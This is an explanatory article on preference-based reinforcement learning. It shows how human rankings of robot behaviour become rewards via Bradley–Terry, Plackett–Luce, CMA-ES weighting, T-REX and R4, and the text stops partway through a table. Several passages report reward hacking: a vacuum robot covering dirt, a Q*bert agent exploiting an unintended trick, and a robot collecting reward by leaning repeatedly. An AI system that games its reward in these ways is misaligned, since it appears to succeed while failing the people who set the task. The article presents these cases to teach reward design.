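# Turning human rankings of behaviour into rewards for learning agents

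## What does it mean to turn a ranking of behaviours into a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated figure, improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Usually somebody writes a formula for the reward beforehand. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead uses people's judgements about which of several behaviours is better. These judgements give an order, but the learning algorithm needs numbers. There is more than one way to convert the order into numbers, and the choice of method affects what the agent ends up doing.

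Take a two-legged robot learning to walk. Many times a second it reads its joint angles, its speed and the tilt of its body, and these readings make up its state. It then picks an action, say a torque for each motor. The *policy* is the rule by which it picks: formally $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the robot runs its policy from a standing start until it falls or the time is up, the record of what happened is a *trajectory*,

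$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n).$$

A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, and people normally see it as a video clip. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number for a single step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. (Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that early ones count for more.)

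The last term is the *reward model*, a function, usually a neural network, fitted to human judgements so that it can score behaviour nobody has judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that modern systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that paying a person to watch and reward all of it would be too expensive. So people judge a small sample and the model extrapolates to the rest.

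### Why not write a formula, or ask for a score?

A formula for good walking is hard to write because the designer has to decide how to weigh speed against steadiness. Suppose the formula gives one point for every metre forward and deducts $w$ points for every lurch. In ten seconds, a sprinting robot covers 20 metres and lurches eight times, while a steady walker covers 10 metres without lurching. Their returns are $20 - 8w$ and $10$. The sprint scores higher if $w = 1$ (12 to 10), but the walk scores higher if $w = 1.5$ (10 to 8). The choice of $w$ therefore decides which gait the robot learns, and the designer can't work out the right value from facts about the robot.

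Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list this sort of trade-off as one of four persistent difficulties with hand-written rewards. A second is that the reward often has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two jobs can conflict. A third is that some events should never happen, such as the patient's death in a simulated cancer treatment used as a test problem. An infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number for a death. The fourth is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt up.

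In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) note that their field has no agreed numerical measure of good walking, or even of stable walking. They tuned the controllers of two real robots using an operator's judgements instead. AMBER had six settings to adjust, which gave 8,000 combinations, and Cassie had twelve settings with eight possible values each, which gave about 69 billion. After each trial, the operator said whether the new gait was better than the one before and labelled it "very bad", "neutral" or "very good". The software used these answers to estimate how much the operator would like each untried combination and to choose the next one to test. Both robots ended up walking stably. A year earlier, in *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots*, Ames (2020)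 had reported stable and natural walking on AMBER in fewer than 50 rounds, using only pairwise preferences and no simulator. The 2021 software adjusted a short list of controller settings, far fewer than the parameters of a neural network policy, but the person's role is the same.

People can sometimes show a robot what to do, and there is a large literature on learning from demonstrations. But a person cannot easily steer a dozen joints at once, and Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Recognising good behaviour is easier. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, compare it to web search, where a user would struggle to name the best pages for a query but can easily click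 on the better ones in a list. They tested this approach in grocery checkout tasks on Baxter, a robot with long jointed arms. The user went down a list of planned movements and clicked on the first one that was better than the one the robot had ranked highest, or took hold of the arm and corrected its movement.

The remaining option is to ask people to score each clip, say out of ten. The annotator (the person doing the judging) then has to keep a scale steady over hundreds of clips. Someone who gives the first decent walk an 8 has little room left for a much better one, and a second annotator's 8 may mean something else. Comparing two clips side by side avoids both problems. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in simulated robotics, though they report this from their experience of the labelling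 work and not from a controlled test. Jain and colleagues assume that each user has a scoring function in mind but do not expect users to be able to state the scores it gives. This premise is plausible, and much of the field relies on it.

### Once round the loop

Here is the whole process for the walking robot, one step at a time.

The robot runs its current policy, which at the start means twitching and falling over, and software cuts the recordings into clips. Annotators watch the clips and put them in order. If there are several annotators, their orders have to be combined. Researchers often do this without comment, so the step is easy to overlook. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, put all the comparisons for a task into one database and fitted the model to all of them, implicitly giving every comparison the same weight regardless of who made it.

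An optimiser then adjusts the reward model until the clips that people ranked higher tend to get higher predicted returns. Most systems do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that people prefer one clip over another to the difference between the clips' predicted returns, or with its extension to full rankings, the Plackett–Luce model. The robot now has a reward for every step it takes, including steps in situations no annotator has seen, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy on that reward for as long as the computing budget allows. The robot moves differently under the new policy, so annotators rank clips of the new behaviour and the process repeats.

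The repetition matters because the first reward model is fitted only to rankings of stumbling. Once the robot starts to take real steps, the model's scores are unreliable, yet the policy is still trained to raise them. New rankings correct the scores for what the robot now does. The stages can overlap, and Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, questioned annotators and fitted the reward model at the same time. But annotators can rank only what the policy shows them, so if no clip contains a good walk, no ranking can favour one. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, report that existing methods still often settle too early on poor policies because they explore the space of preferences badly.

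A system can also learn from rankings without a reward model. Wirth and colleagues describe methods that adjust the policy directly to fit the preferences, and others that learn only to predict which of two behaviours a person would pick. But a reward model has practical advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that engineers can test it by itself before any robot acts on it, and that the agent can keep practising with behaviour that no one has labelled.

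Annotators can give their judgement in several forms, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes along with some hybrids. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator picks the better of two clips. In a full ranking, they order three or more clips from best to worst. In a best-of-several choice, they pick one favourite from a set and leave the rest unordered. In a rating, they judge each clip separately, with a number or a label such as "bad" or "good".

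These forms ask people for different amounts of information. Numeric ratings of four clips imply a ranking (with ties if two clips get the same rating), and a ranking of four clips implies six pairwise comparisons, but the comparisons don't determine the ratings. The most informative form may not always be the best one to ask for. Wirth and colleagues observe that a ranking contains more information than a single preference, but that it is unclear whether people can provide the extra information reliably.

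### Where the method came from

People trained agents by giving them rewards directly well before anyone tried rankings. Kaufmann and colleagues date the preference-based approach to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, designed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* for swarms of small robots, which are hard to simulate well and for which nobody knows in advance what each robot should do. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the algorithm fitted a score to the ranking. The score was a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spent in each situation its sensors could distinguish. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search used the expert's verdicts without a fitted score. The other group, Cheng and colleagues,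 ranked the actions available in a given state by trying each one. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) chose more carefully which behaviour to show next, and got competent policies on two small test problems from about two dozen rankings. The same year, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole runs with pairs of short clips that began in the same state, arguing that an expert can take in a clip more easily than a complete solution. In the maze work and in the tests by Wilson and colleagues, the expert was a synthetic labeller, a program that is given the experimenter's goal and does not tire. Those results therefore show that the algorithms can learn from comparisons of that kind, but provide little evidence about learning from people.

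In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the next large change by using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. The earlier systems from Akrour's group had handled problems with up to four degrees of freedom and scored behaviour with a simple weighted sum. The same basic idea could now handle simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as Atari video games. The experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but the human time rose less than tenfold because the clips were shorter, at one or two seconds each. Paid contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm answered many of the questions. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, at first for the same idea. It now covers other kinds of feedback too, and most people know it from the training of language models. Roboticists have kept the older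 name and still work on the method. In *DAPPER*, for example, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2026) are trying to teach robots skills while asking people fewer questions.

### Five people, four clips

With a single annotator who never wavers, the step from a ranking to a reward is mostly a technical matter. It gets harder when people want different things. Suppose five people each watch the same four clips of the walking robot. In clip A the robot sprints but lurches. In clip B it walks steadily, in clip C it shuffles, and in clip D it stands still. Their rankings come out like this:

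| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | A (sprint) | B (walk) | C (shuffle) | D (stand) |
| Two people | B (walk) | C (shuffle) | D (stand) | A (sprint) |

Neither group has necessarily made a mistake. The three may care about getting across the room and see the lurching as a detail. The two may expect a lurching robot to fall on somebody eventually, and would prefer that it not move at all. Better instructions might reduce their disagreement, or might only make it clearer.

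Three people rank the sprint first and the other two rank it last, while everyone ranks the steady walk first or second. Which clip should the robot imitate? An ordinary reward model cannot represent this disagreement. It gives each clip one return, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

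## How does one ranking become a set of numbers?

One of the three people who ranked the sprint (A) first put the walk (B) second, the shuffle (C) third and standing (D) last. Her ranking doesn't show whether she thought the walk was nearly as good as the sprint or barely better than the shuffle. Converting the ranking into rewards requires deciding how large those gaps are. Some methods fix the gaps in advance, while others infer them from a model of how people choose, which is hard to do from only one ranking.

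### Points by position

The simplest conversion gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Because the steps are equal, the sprint beats the walk by exactly as much as the shuffle beats standing still, though nothing in her ranking supports this. If she loved the sprint and found the other three clips almost equally dull, her ranking and the resulting points would be the same.

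The steps can also be unequal. A well-known example comes from CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that engineers use for jobs such as tuning a robot's controller settings. CMA-ES keeps a cloud of possible settings around a centre. In each round it draws a batch of candidates from the cloud, ranks them, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half. It also stretches the cloud in the directions that have worked well. The algorithm depends only on the ranking of the candidates, as Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, points out, so a person's ranking can drive it just as well as a formula can. In a batch of $\lambda$ candidates, the one in place $i$ gets the raw weight

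$$w_i = \ln\frac{\lambda+1}{2} - \ln i.$$

For four clips, the raw weights are 0.92, 0.22, −0.18 and −0.47. To move the centre, CMA-ES uses only the positive weights, rescaled to add up to one, so the sprint counts for 0.80, the walk for 0.20, and the other two clips for nothing. The gap between neighbouring raw weights shrinks from 0.69 between first and second place to 0.29 between third and fourth. Using logarithmic weights therefore assumes that differences near the top matter more.

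Other rules are also in use. *The Modular CMA-ES* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can assemble more than 14 million variants of the method. Logarithmic weights are still the default, but users can switch to equal weights for all selected candidates, or to weights whose gaps halve from each place to the next. *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) treats equal weighting of the top group as an older special case. The table shows the numbers four such rules give our four clips, rescaled so that first place always gets 3 and last place 0.

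| Rule | A (sprint) | B (walk) | C (shuffle) | D (stand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Halving gaps | 3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Top half equal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The walk's value ranges from 1.3 to 3 depending on the rule, and the annotator's ranking gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

The justification for the logarithmic rule comes from the mathematics of search. *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019) traces it to work by Arnold, who calculated which weights make the search fastest on a simple bowl-shaped problem with infinitely many dimensions. The logarithmic formula approximates the positive half of those weights. On that problem, the ideal weights make the search 2.475 times faster than the best scheme that weights all selected candidates equally. This is a good reason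 to use them for moving a search centre, but it has no bearing on how much a person prefers one behaviour to another. Hansen also describes equal steps within the better half as a "simple and reasonable setting". Using these weights as rewards adds the assumption that they reflect strength of preference, which CMA-ES doesn't need.

Another weakness of position points is that they depend on the other clips in the set. If the shuffle were ranked against three clips of the robot falling over, it would earn 3 points, as many as the sprint earned here. A reward model trained on both sets would have to rate the shuffle as both excellent and poor. To avoid this, a method has to give each clip a single score that holds in every comparison, and find the scores that best explain the rankings.

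### Bradley–Terry: scores that explain choices

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this for pairs. Let $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ be the scores of two clips, which in a reward model are their predicted returns. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

The probability that a person picks the higher-scoring clip depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 for a gap of 1, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. Adding 100 to every clip's score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. The model assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that they make more "wrong" choices when two clips are close in value. This assumption links the size of a gap to how often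 a person would pick the better clip.

To fit the scores, an optimiser needs a measure of how badly they explain the person's choice. The usual measure is the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually chose:

$$L = -\ln P(A \succ B) = \ln\left(1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}\right).$$

The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicted the choice, and large when it confidently predicted the opposite. The optimiser reduces the loss by gradient descent, which means moving each score a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Write $p$ for the model's current probability of the choice the person made, and $\eta$ for the step size. One step then does this:

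$$R(A) \leftarrow R(A) + \eta(1-p), \qquad R(B) \leftarrow R(B) - \eta(1-p).$$

Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. Suppose both scores start at 0 and the step size is 1. The model gives A's win a probability of 0.5, so A rises to 0.5 and B falls to −0.5. The gap is now 1, which raises the probability of A winning to 0.73. If the optimiser uses the same comparison again, each score therefore moves by only 0.27. If instead the scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, and the person picks B, the model had given that choice a probability of 0.27. Each score then moves by 0.73, and B overtakes A after one step.

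With a neural network the scores cannot move independently like this. The optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, and the same adjustment changes the scores of similar clips, including ones that nobody has judged. (The model also has to split each clip's return among the time steps, which raises problems of its own.)

### Plackett–Luce: a ranking as a series of choices

Our annotator ranked four clips, and Bradley–Terry covers only two at a time. The Plackett–Luce model extends it by imagining that she builds her ranking from the top down. She picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each pick, a clip's chance is its exponentiated score divided by the total for the clips still available. For $K$ clips $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

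$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{R(\tau_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Suppose the current scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, C and D. The chance that she picks A first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0+e^{-1}) = 0.644$. She then picks B from the remaining three with a chance of 0.665, and C over D with a chance of 0.731. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a chance of about 0.31. If all the scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a chance of about 0.04. Sorting the clips by score always gives the most probable ranking, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes, so 0.31 is the highest of the 24 probabilities.

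With two clips, the product has only one factor, $e^{R(A)}/(e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. In a longer list, the Plackett–Luce probability that A finishes anywhere above B is still the Bradley–Terry probability for A and B, whatever the other clips are. The shuffle's score therefore doesn't change when it appears beside three falls, though the ranking becomes more probable under the model.

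Fitting works as before, by adjusting the scores to reduce the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used rankings in both of the ways described so far. Participants repeatedly ranked a few candidate behaviours to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. Each ranking moved the CMA-ES search towards better behaviours and updated a Plackett–Luce estimate of how much the participant cared about each feature. Plain CMA-ES tends to offer candidates that look alike, which makes people's rankings noisy, so the software grouped the candidates into clusters and showed one from the centre of each.

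### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Many systems skip Plackett–Luce and split the ranking into pairs, which is called rank-breaking. A ranking of $K$ items implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise results, so four clips give six and ten clips give 45. The software then fits the pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, as if the person had judged each pair separately.

With the same scores as before, the six pairs have these probabilities:

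| Pair | Score gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.881 |
| B over D | 2 | 0.881 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 |

Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives about 0.29, a little below the 0.31 from Plackett–Luce. Each probability is correct by itself, but multiplying them wrongly assumes that the six results are independent.

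The comparisons within a ranking depend on each other, as a second way of describing Plackett–Luce shows. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) describes a person adding one random disturbance to each item's score, then sorting the items by the disturbed scores. The disturbances come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Clip A's single disturbance affects its comparisons with B, C and D alike. If A beat B, it probably had a favourable disturbance, which also makes it more likely to beat C. In our example, A beats C with a probability of 0.88 in general but 0.91 once we know that it beat B. Multiplying the separate probabilities amounts to drawing new disturbances for each comparison, which misses this link.

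Plackett–Luce gives a higher probability than the separate pairs at every pick except the last. It gives A a 0.644 chance of beating all three rivals at once, while the probabilities for the three separate pairs multiply to 0.613. For B against C and D, the figures are 0.665 and 0.644. The last pick involves only two clips, so both methods give 0.731.

Independent comparisons can also contradict each other. Six comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, of which only 24 form a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With our scores, the product rule gives these 40 combinations about 28 per cent of the total probability, although a ranking can never contain a cycle.

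*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) confirms that the pairs from a full breaking can serve as Bradley–Terry data, although this loses the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, both fits converge on the right answer as the rankings accumulate. With enough rankings, the full Plackett–Luce fit is more efficient, meaning that it needs less data to get equally close. Rank-breaking therefore wastes some information but introduces no lasting error, at least when people choose as Plackett–Luce describes. The full fit may still not work better in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh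 in which a rank-breaking method computed faster and performed better than the full fit on the same rankings.

The two fits also space the clips differently at first, when they have only one ranking. If all four scores start at zero and each fit takes one step of size 1, rank-breaking moves A, B, C and D to 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which are evenly spaced, like the 3, 2, 1, 0 points. Plackett–Luce moves them to 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, with the widest gap at the bottom, because losing a pick between two clips lowers the loser's score more than losing a pick among four. The logarithmic weights of CMA-ES instead put the widest gap at the top.

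### T-REX: learning from ranked attempts

The standard early example of rank-breaking with a neural network is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn from mediocre demonstrations and outperform the demonstrator. A method that copies demonstrations will usually do about as well as the person or program it copies, but a ranking also shows the direction of improvement. If the third-best run is better than the fourth because the robot travelled further, a reward model might learn that distance is good and go on to favour distances that no demonstration reached.

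T-REX starts with a handful of runs ranked from worst to best. Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. So the software picks two runs at random, cuts a short snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked run as better. It can repeat this thousands of times. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets for the robots, and 6,000 pairs of snippets of 50 to 100 observations for most of the games. Some labels are bound to be wrong, since a good run can contain a bad moment. In the games, the snippet from the better run never started earlier than the snippet from the worse one, to avoid comparing the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one.

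The network takes one state at a time and outputs a reward. The software adds up the rewards over each snippet and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the two totals. The agent then trains on the learned reward without further human input.

The robot tests used simulations of the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent, and the simulator's true reward supplied the ranking. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the T-REX policies travelled significantly further than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality. On Ant, the learned reward followed the true one less closely, and the policy did worse than the demonstrator with the better set of demonstrations. The robots also received a standard penalty for using large forces, but Brown and colleagues checked that this penalty alone did not produce forward movement.

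In the Atari games, the network's only input was the screen, with the score and number of lives hidden. The T-REX figures below are the best average from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

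T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, more than doubling its score in four, but failed completely in Hero. A high score did not always mean that the model had learned the right reward. In Q*bert the learned reward predicted the true scores poorly, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong the model learned to give higher rewards to long games with no clear winner.

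Brown and colleagues also tested the method on rankings that contain mistakes. On Hopper they swapped neighbouring runs in the ranking, and the method performed well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. For the games, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare videos of the demonstrations. Each pair received six judgements, and the most common became its label. The labels agreed with the true scores for between 63 and 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The method therefore works with human rankings, though less reliably than the main results suggest.

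The same group then removed the human ranking altogether. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then runs the copy with more and more random actions mixed in and assumes that noisier runs are worse. With 20 noise levels and five runs at each, this gave 100 ranked runs for a robot task, and T-REX learned a reward from them. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77 per cent on Hopper and 418 per cent on HalfCheetah. On Pong, the policy scored −9.5 against the best demonstration's 14. The automatic ranking depends on the demonstrator being clearly better than random. It also can't record a preference that the demonstrations don't already show, so our two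 cautious annotators, who rank the sprint last, could not use it to correct a sprinting demonstrator.

### Why a perfectly consistent ranking has no finite answer

Neither Bradley–Terry nor Plackett–Luce has a finite best set of scores for a single ranking with no contradictions. The earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gave the ranking A, B, C, D a probability of 0.31. Doubling them raises the probability to 0.66, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.98. The order stays the same, but larger gaps always fit better because none of the person's choices contradict the scores. The probability approaches 1 without reaching it, so an optimiser with unlimited time would keep pushing the scores apart forever.

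Each time the optimiser revisits "A over B", the gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's by $\eta(1-p)$. The steps get smaller as $p$ approaches 1, but they never change direction. Only a contrary judgement can narrow the gap between the scores. If the annotator compared A and B four times and chose A three times, the best-fitting gap would be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The model therefore learns the size of the gap from her inconsistency, and if she always chooses A, it learns only that A ranks above B.

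The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores to the loss. Suppose A has beaten B once and the penalty is $\frac{c}{2}\left(R(A)^2+R(B)^2\right)$, where $c$ sets its strength. The comparison pushes the two scores apart until the penalty balances it, which gives a gap of about 2.1 when $c = 0.1$ and about 3.9 when $c = 0.01$. The scores are now finite, but the gap depends largely on the engineer's choice of $c$. Stopping training early has a similar effect, as does starting from a prior, a statement of which reward weights are plausible before any rankings arrive, as Dennler and colleagues do.

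Engineers also rescale the reward after fitting it. In the robot tests, T-REX trained five reward networks, divided each network's output by that output's standard deviation, and averaged the results. In the games, it used an S-shaped function to map every reward to between 0 and 1. Both steps make the reward easier for the learning algorithm to use, but neither recovers how strongly anyone preferred one run to another.

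Very large gaps have another drawback. Katkuri and colleagues describe a result by Xu and Kankanhalli, who found that both models become fragile when preferences are almost certain, although Plackett–Luce is the more robust of the two. For example, suppose A and C each beat B 99 per cent of the time. A and C then have equal scores, so the model gives A a 50 per cent chance of beating C. If A's rate against B rises to 99.9 per cent, that chance jumps to 91 per cent, although nobody has compared A with C. Estimating the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent reliably would take thousands of judgements.

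### Fitting the ranks directly

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, which avoids this endless stretching by scoring the model on the order of its predictions. People give ratings, for example 0 for "bad", 1 for "neutral" and 2 for "good", and the software builds rankings from them.

At each training step, the software draws one clip at random from each rating class, so it knows the correct order of the clips it has drawn. The reward model predicts the return of each clip. A sorting routine turns the predicted returns into ranks, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's predicted rank and its rating:

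$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{R}(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of classes, $\hat{R}(\tau_i)$ is the predicted rank of clip $\tau_i$ and $c(\tau_i)$ is its rating. Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three clips that people rated 1, 2 and 0. If the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the first and third clips are each one place out, so the loss is $(1+0+1)/3$, or about 0.67. The optimiser then adjusts the reward model to reduce this, and the next step draws new clips.

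Ordinary ranks would make that adjustment impossible because gradient descent needs a slope. If a clip's predicted return rises slightly, its rank normally stays the same, then jumps by one when it passes another clip. R4 therefore uses a differentiable sort, which produces "soft" ranks that change gradually. For predicted returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the exact ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks in the R4 paper's illustration are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. A setting controls the amount of smoothing, and more smoothing gives a more useful slope but less accurate ranks. In one test task, 83 per cent of the runs with this setting between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

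With exact ranks, the loss is zero as soon as the order is right. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 do as well as scores of 200, 1 and 0, so the loss does not push them further apart. Kharyal and colleagues proved that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with zero loss are exactly those that put clips from different classes in the right order. The result still holds when the soft ranks are slightly off, by up to about 0.41 of a place with four classes. If the ratings do contain errors, the method can still recover the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. The proof covers only the order, so the learned gaps may not match anyone's preferences. The gaps that the agent is trained on depend on the network and how the optimiser happened to reach a solution.

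Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with an earlier rating-based method, which needs fixed boundaries between the classes and pulls every clip in a class towards the same return. With simulated ratings on three robot tasks, agents trained on R4's rewards either learned significantly faster or finished with higher returns in every task. The team then ran six harder tasks, in which ratings arrived while the agent was learning, and added three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others in three tasks and finished with higher returns in four. Each method received the same number of answers, but the annotator has to watch two clips for a comparison and only one for a rating. R4 also had its own rules for when to ask for ratings and which clips to show. The team tried removing these rules in three tasks, and R4 did about as well without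 them in two.

Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, of Hopper, or of both. They could choose their own scales, which ranged from four to twelve classes, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true return. With 100 ratings per person for each task, R4's policies reached an average return of 1,410 on Hopper, against 724 for the earlier rating method, and were also clearly better at reaching. R4 did only slightly worse than it had with simulated ratings. This is encouraging, but the comparison using human ratings included none of the pairwise methods. The participants had also read instructions on which behaviours counted as better, for example that several hops were better than one, so they had less room to disagree about the goal than our five people watching a robot sprint.

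## How is a judgement of a whole clip divided among its moments?

An annotator who prefers one clip of the walking robot to another gives a single answer about dozens of steps, but the learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. The annotator's answer doesn't specify how to divide the credit for a clip among those steps.

### Adding up the steps

Researchers usually assume that a clip's score is the sum of its step rewards. They call this sum the partial return, because a clip covers only part of a trajectory. Christiano and colleagues put it into the Bradley–Terry formula in 2017, and Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) report in *SP3O* that most work in the field has assumed it since. The sum has no discounting, so a stumble in the first half-second of a clip lowers the score as much as one at the end.

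A sum does not determine its parts. Suppose that in clip A the robot leans forward, pushes off and lands, one step each, and that in clip B it stands still for three steps. Standing earns 0, and the fitted score for clip A is 3. All of these step rewards are consistent with that:

| Split | Lean | Push | Land | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
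| All at the start | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 5 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The four splits give the same probability that the annotator prefers A, so her answer is no evidence for one split over another. But they would train the robot to behave differently. If all the reward comes at the end, the robot gets no sign of progress until it first lands a step, which slows learning. If it all comes at the start, the robot can lean forward, straighten up and lean again, collecting a reward of 3 each time without going anywhere.

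Other clips can narrow the choice if they share some steps. If the robot leans, pushes and falls in clip C, and the annotator prefers A to C, then landing must earn more than falling. But if leaning and pushing always occur together, no comparison can show how much of the reward belongs to each. Comparing single frames would avoid the problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on their robot tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that comparing whole trajectories makes the problem worse.

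Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty to choose among the possible fits. The penalty is the average squared reward in a clip plus the average squared change from one step to the next. The even split above has a penalty of 1, the two lopsided splits 7.5 each, and the mixed split 73.5, so the optimiser favours the even one. This is a sensible default, but it reflects an engineer's preference for smooth rewards. If the annotator chose clip A because of the landing, the even split is wrong. In their simulated navigation task, Nayak and colleagues also asked for reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the network to predict these along with the choices. A reason gives some idea of what mattered, but it still applies to the whole clip.

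### Why an added constant matters

Comparisons of equal-length clips also give no information, however many there are, about a constant $c$ added to the reward for every step, and this gap can do more damage. The constant raises the score of an $L$-step clip by $cL$. If both clips have $L$ steps, the additions cancel, because the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The constant would be harmless if every run of the task, or episode, lasted equally long, because every behaviour would gain the same total. But many episodes end early because the robot reaches a goal or falls over.

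Suppose a robot has to walk through a door. The episode ends when it goes through, when it falls, or after 100 steps. The only rewards are the constant, which the robot receives at every step, and 5 for going through the door.

| Constant per step | Goes straight through (20 steps) | Waits, then goes through at step 100 | Falls at once (1 step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1 | −25 | −0.3 |
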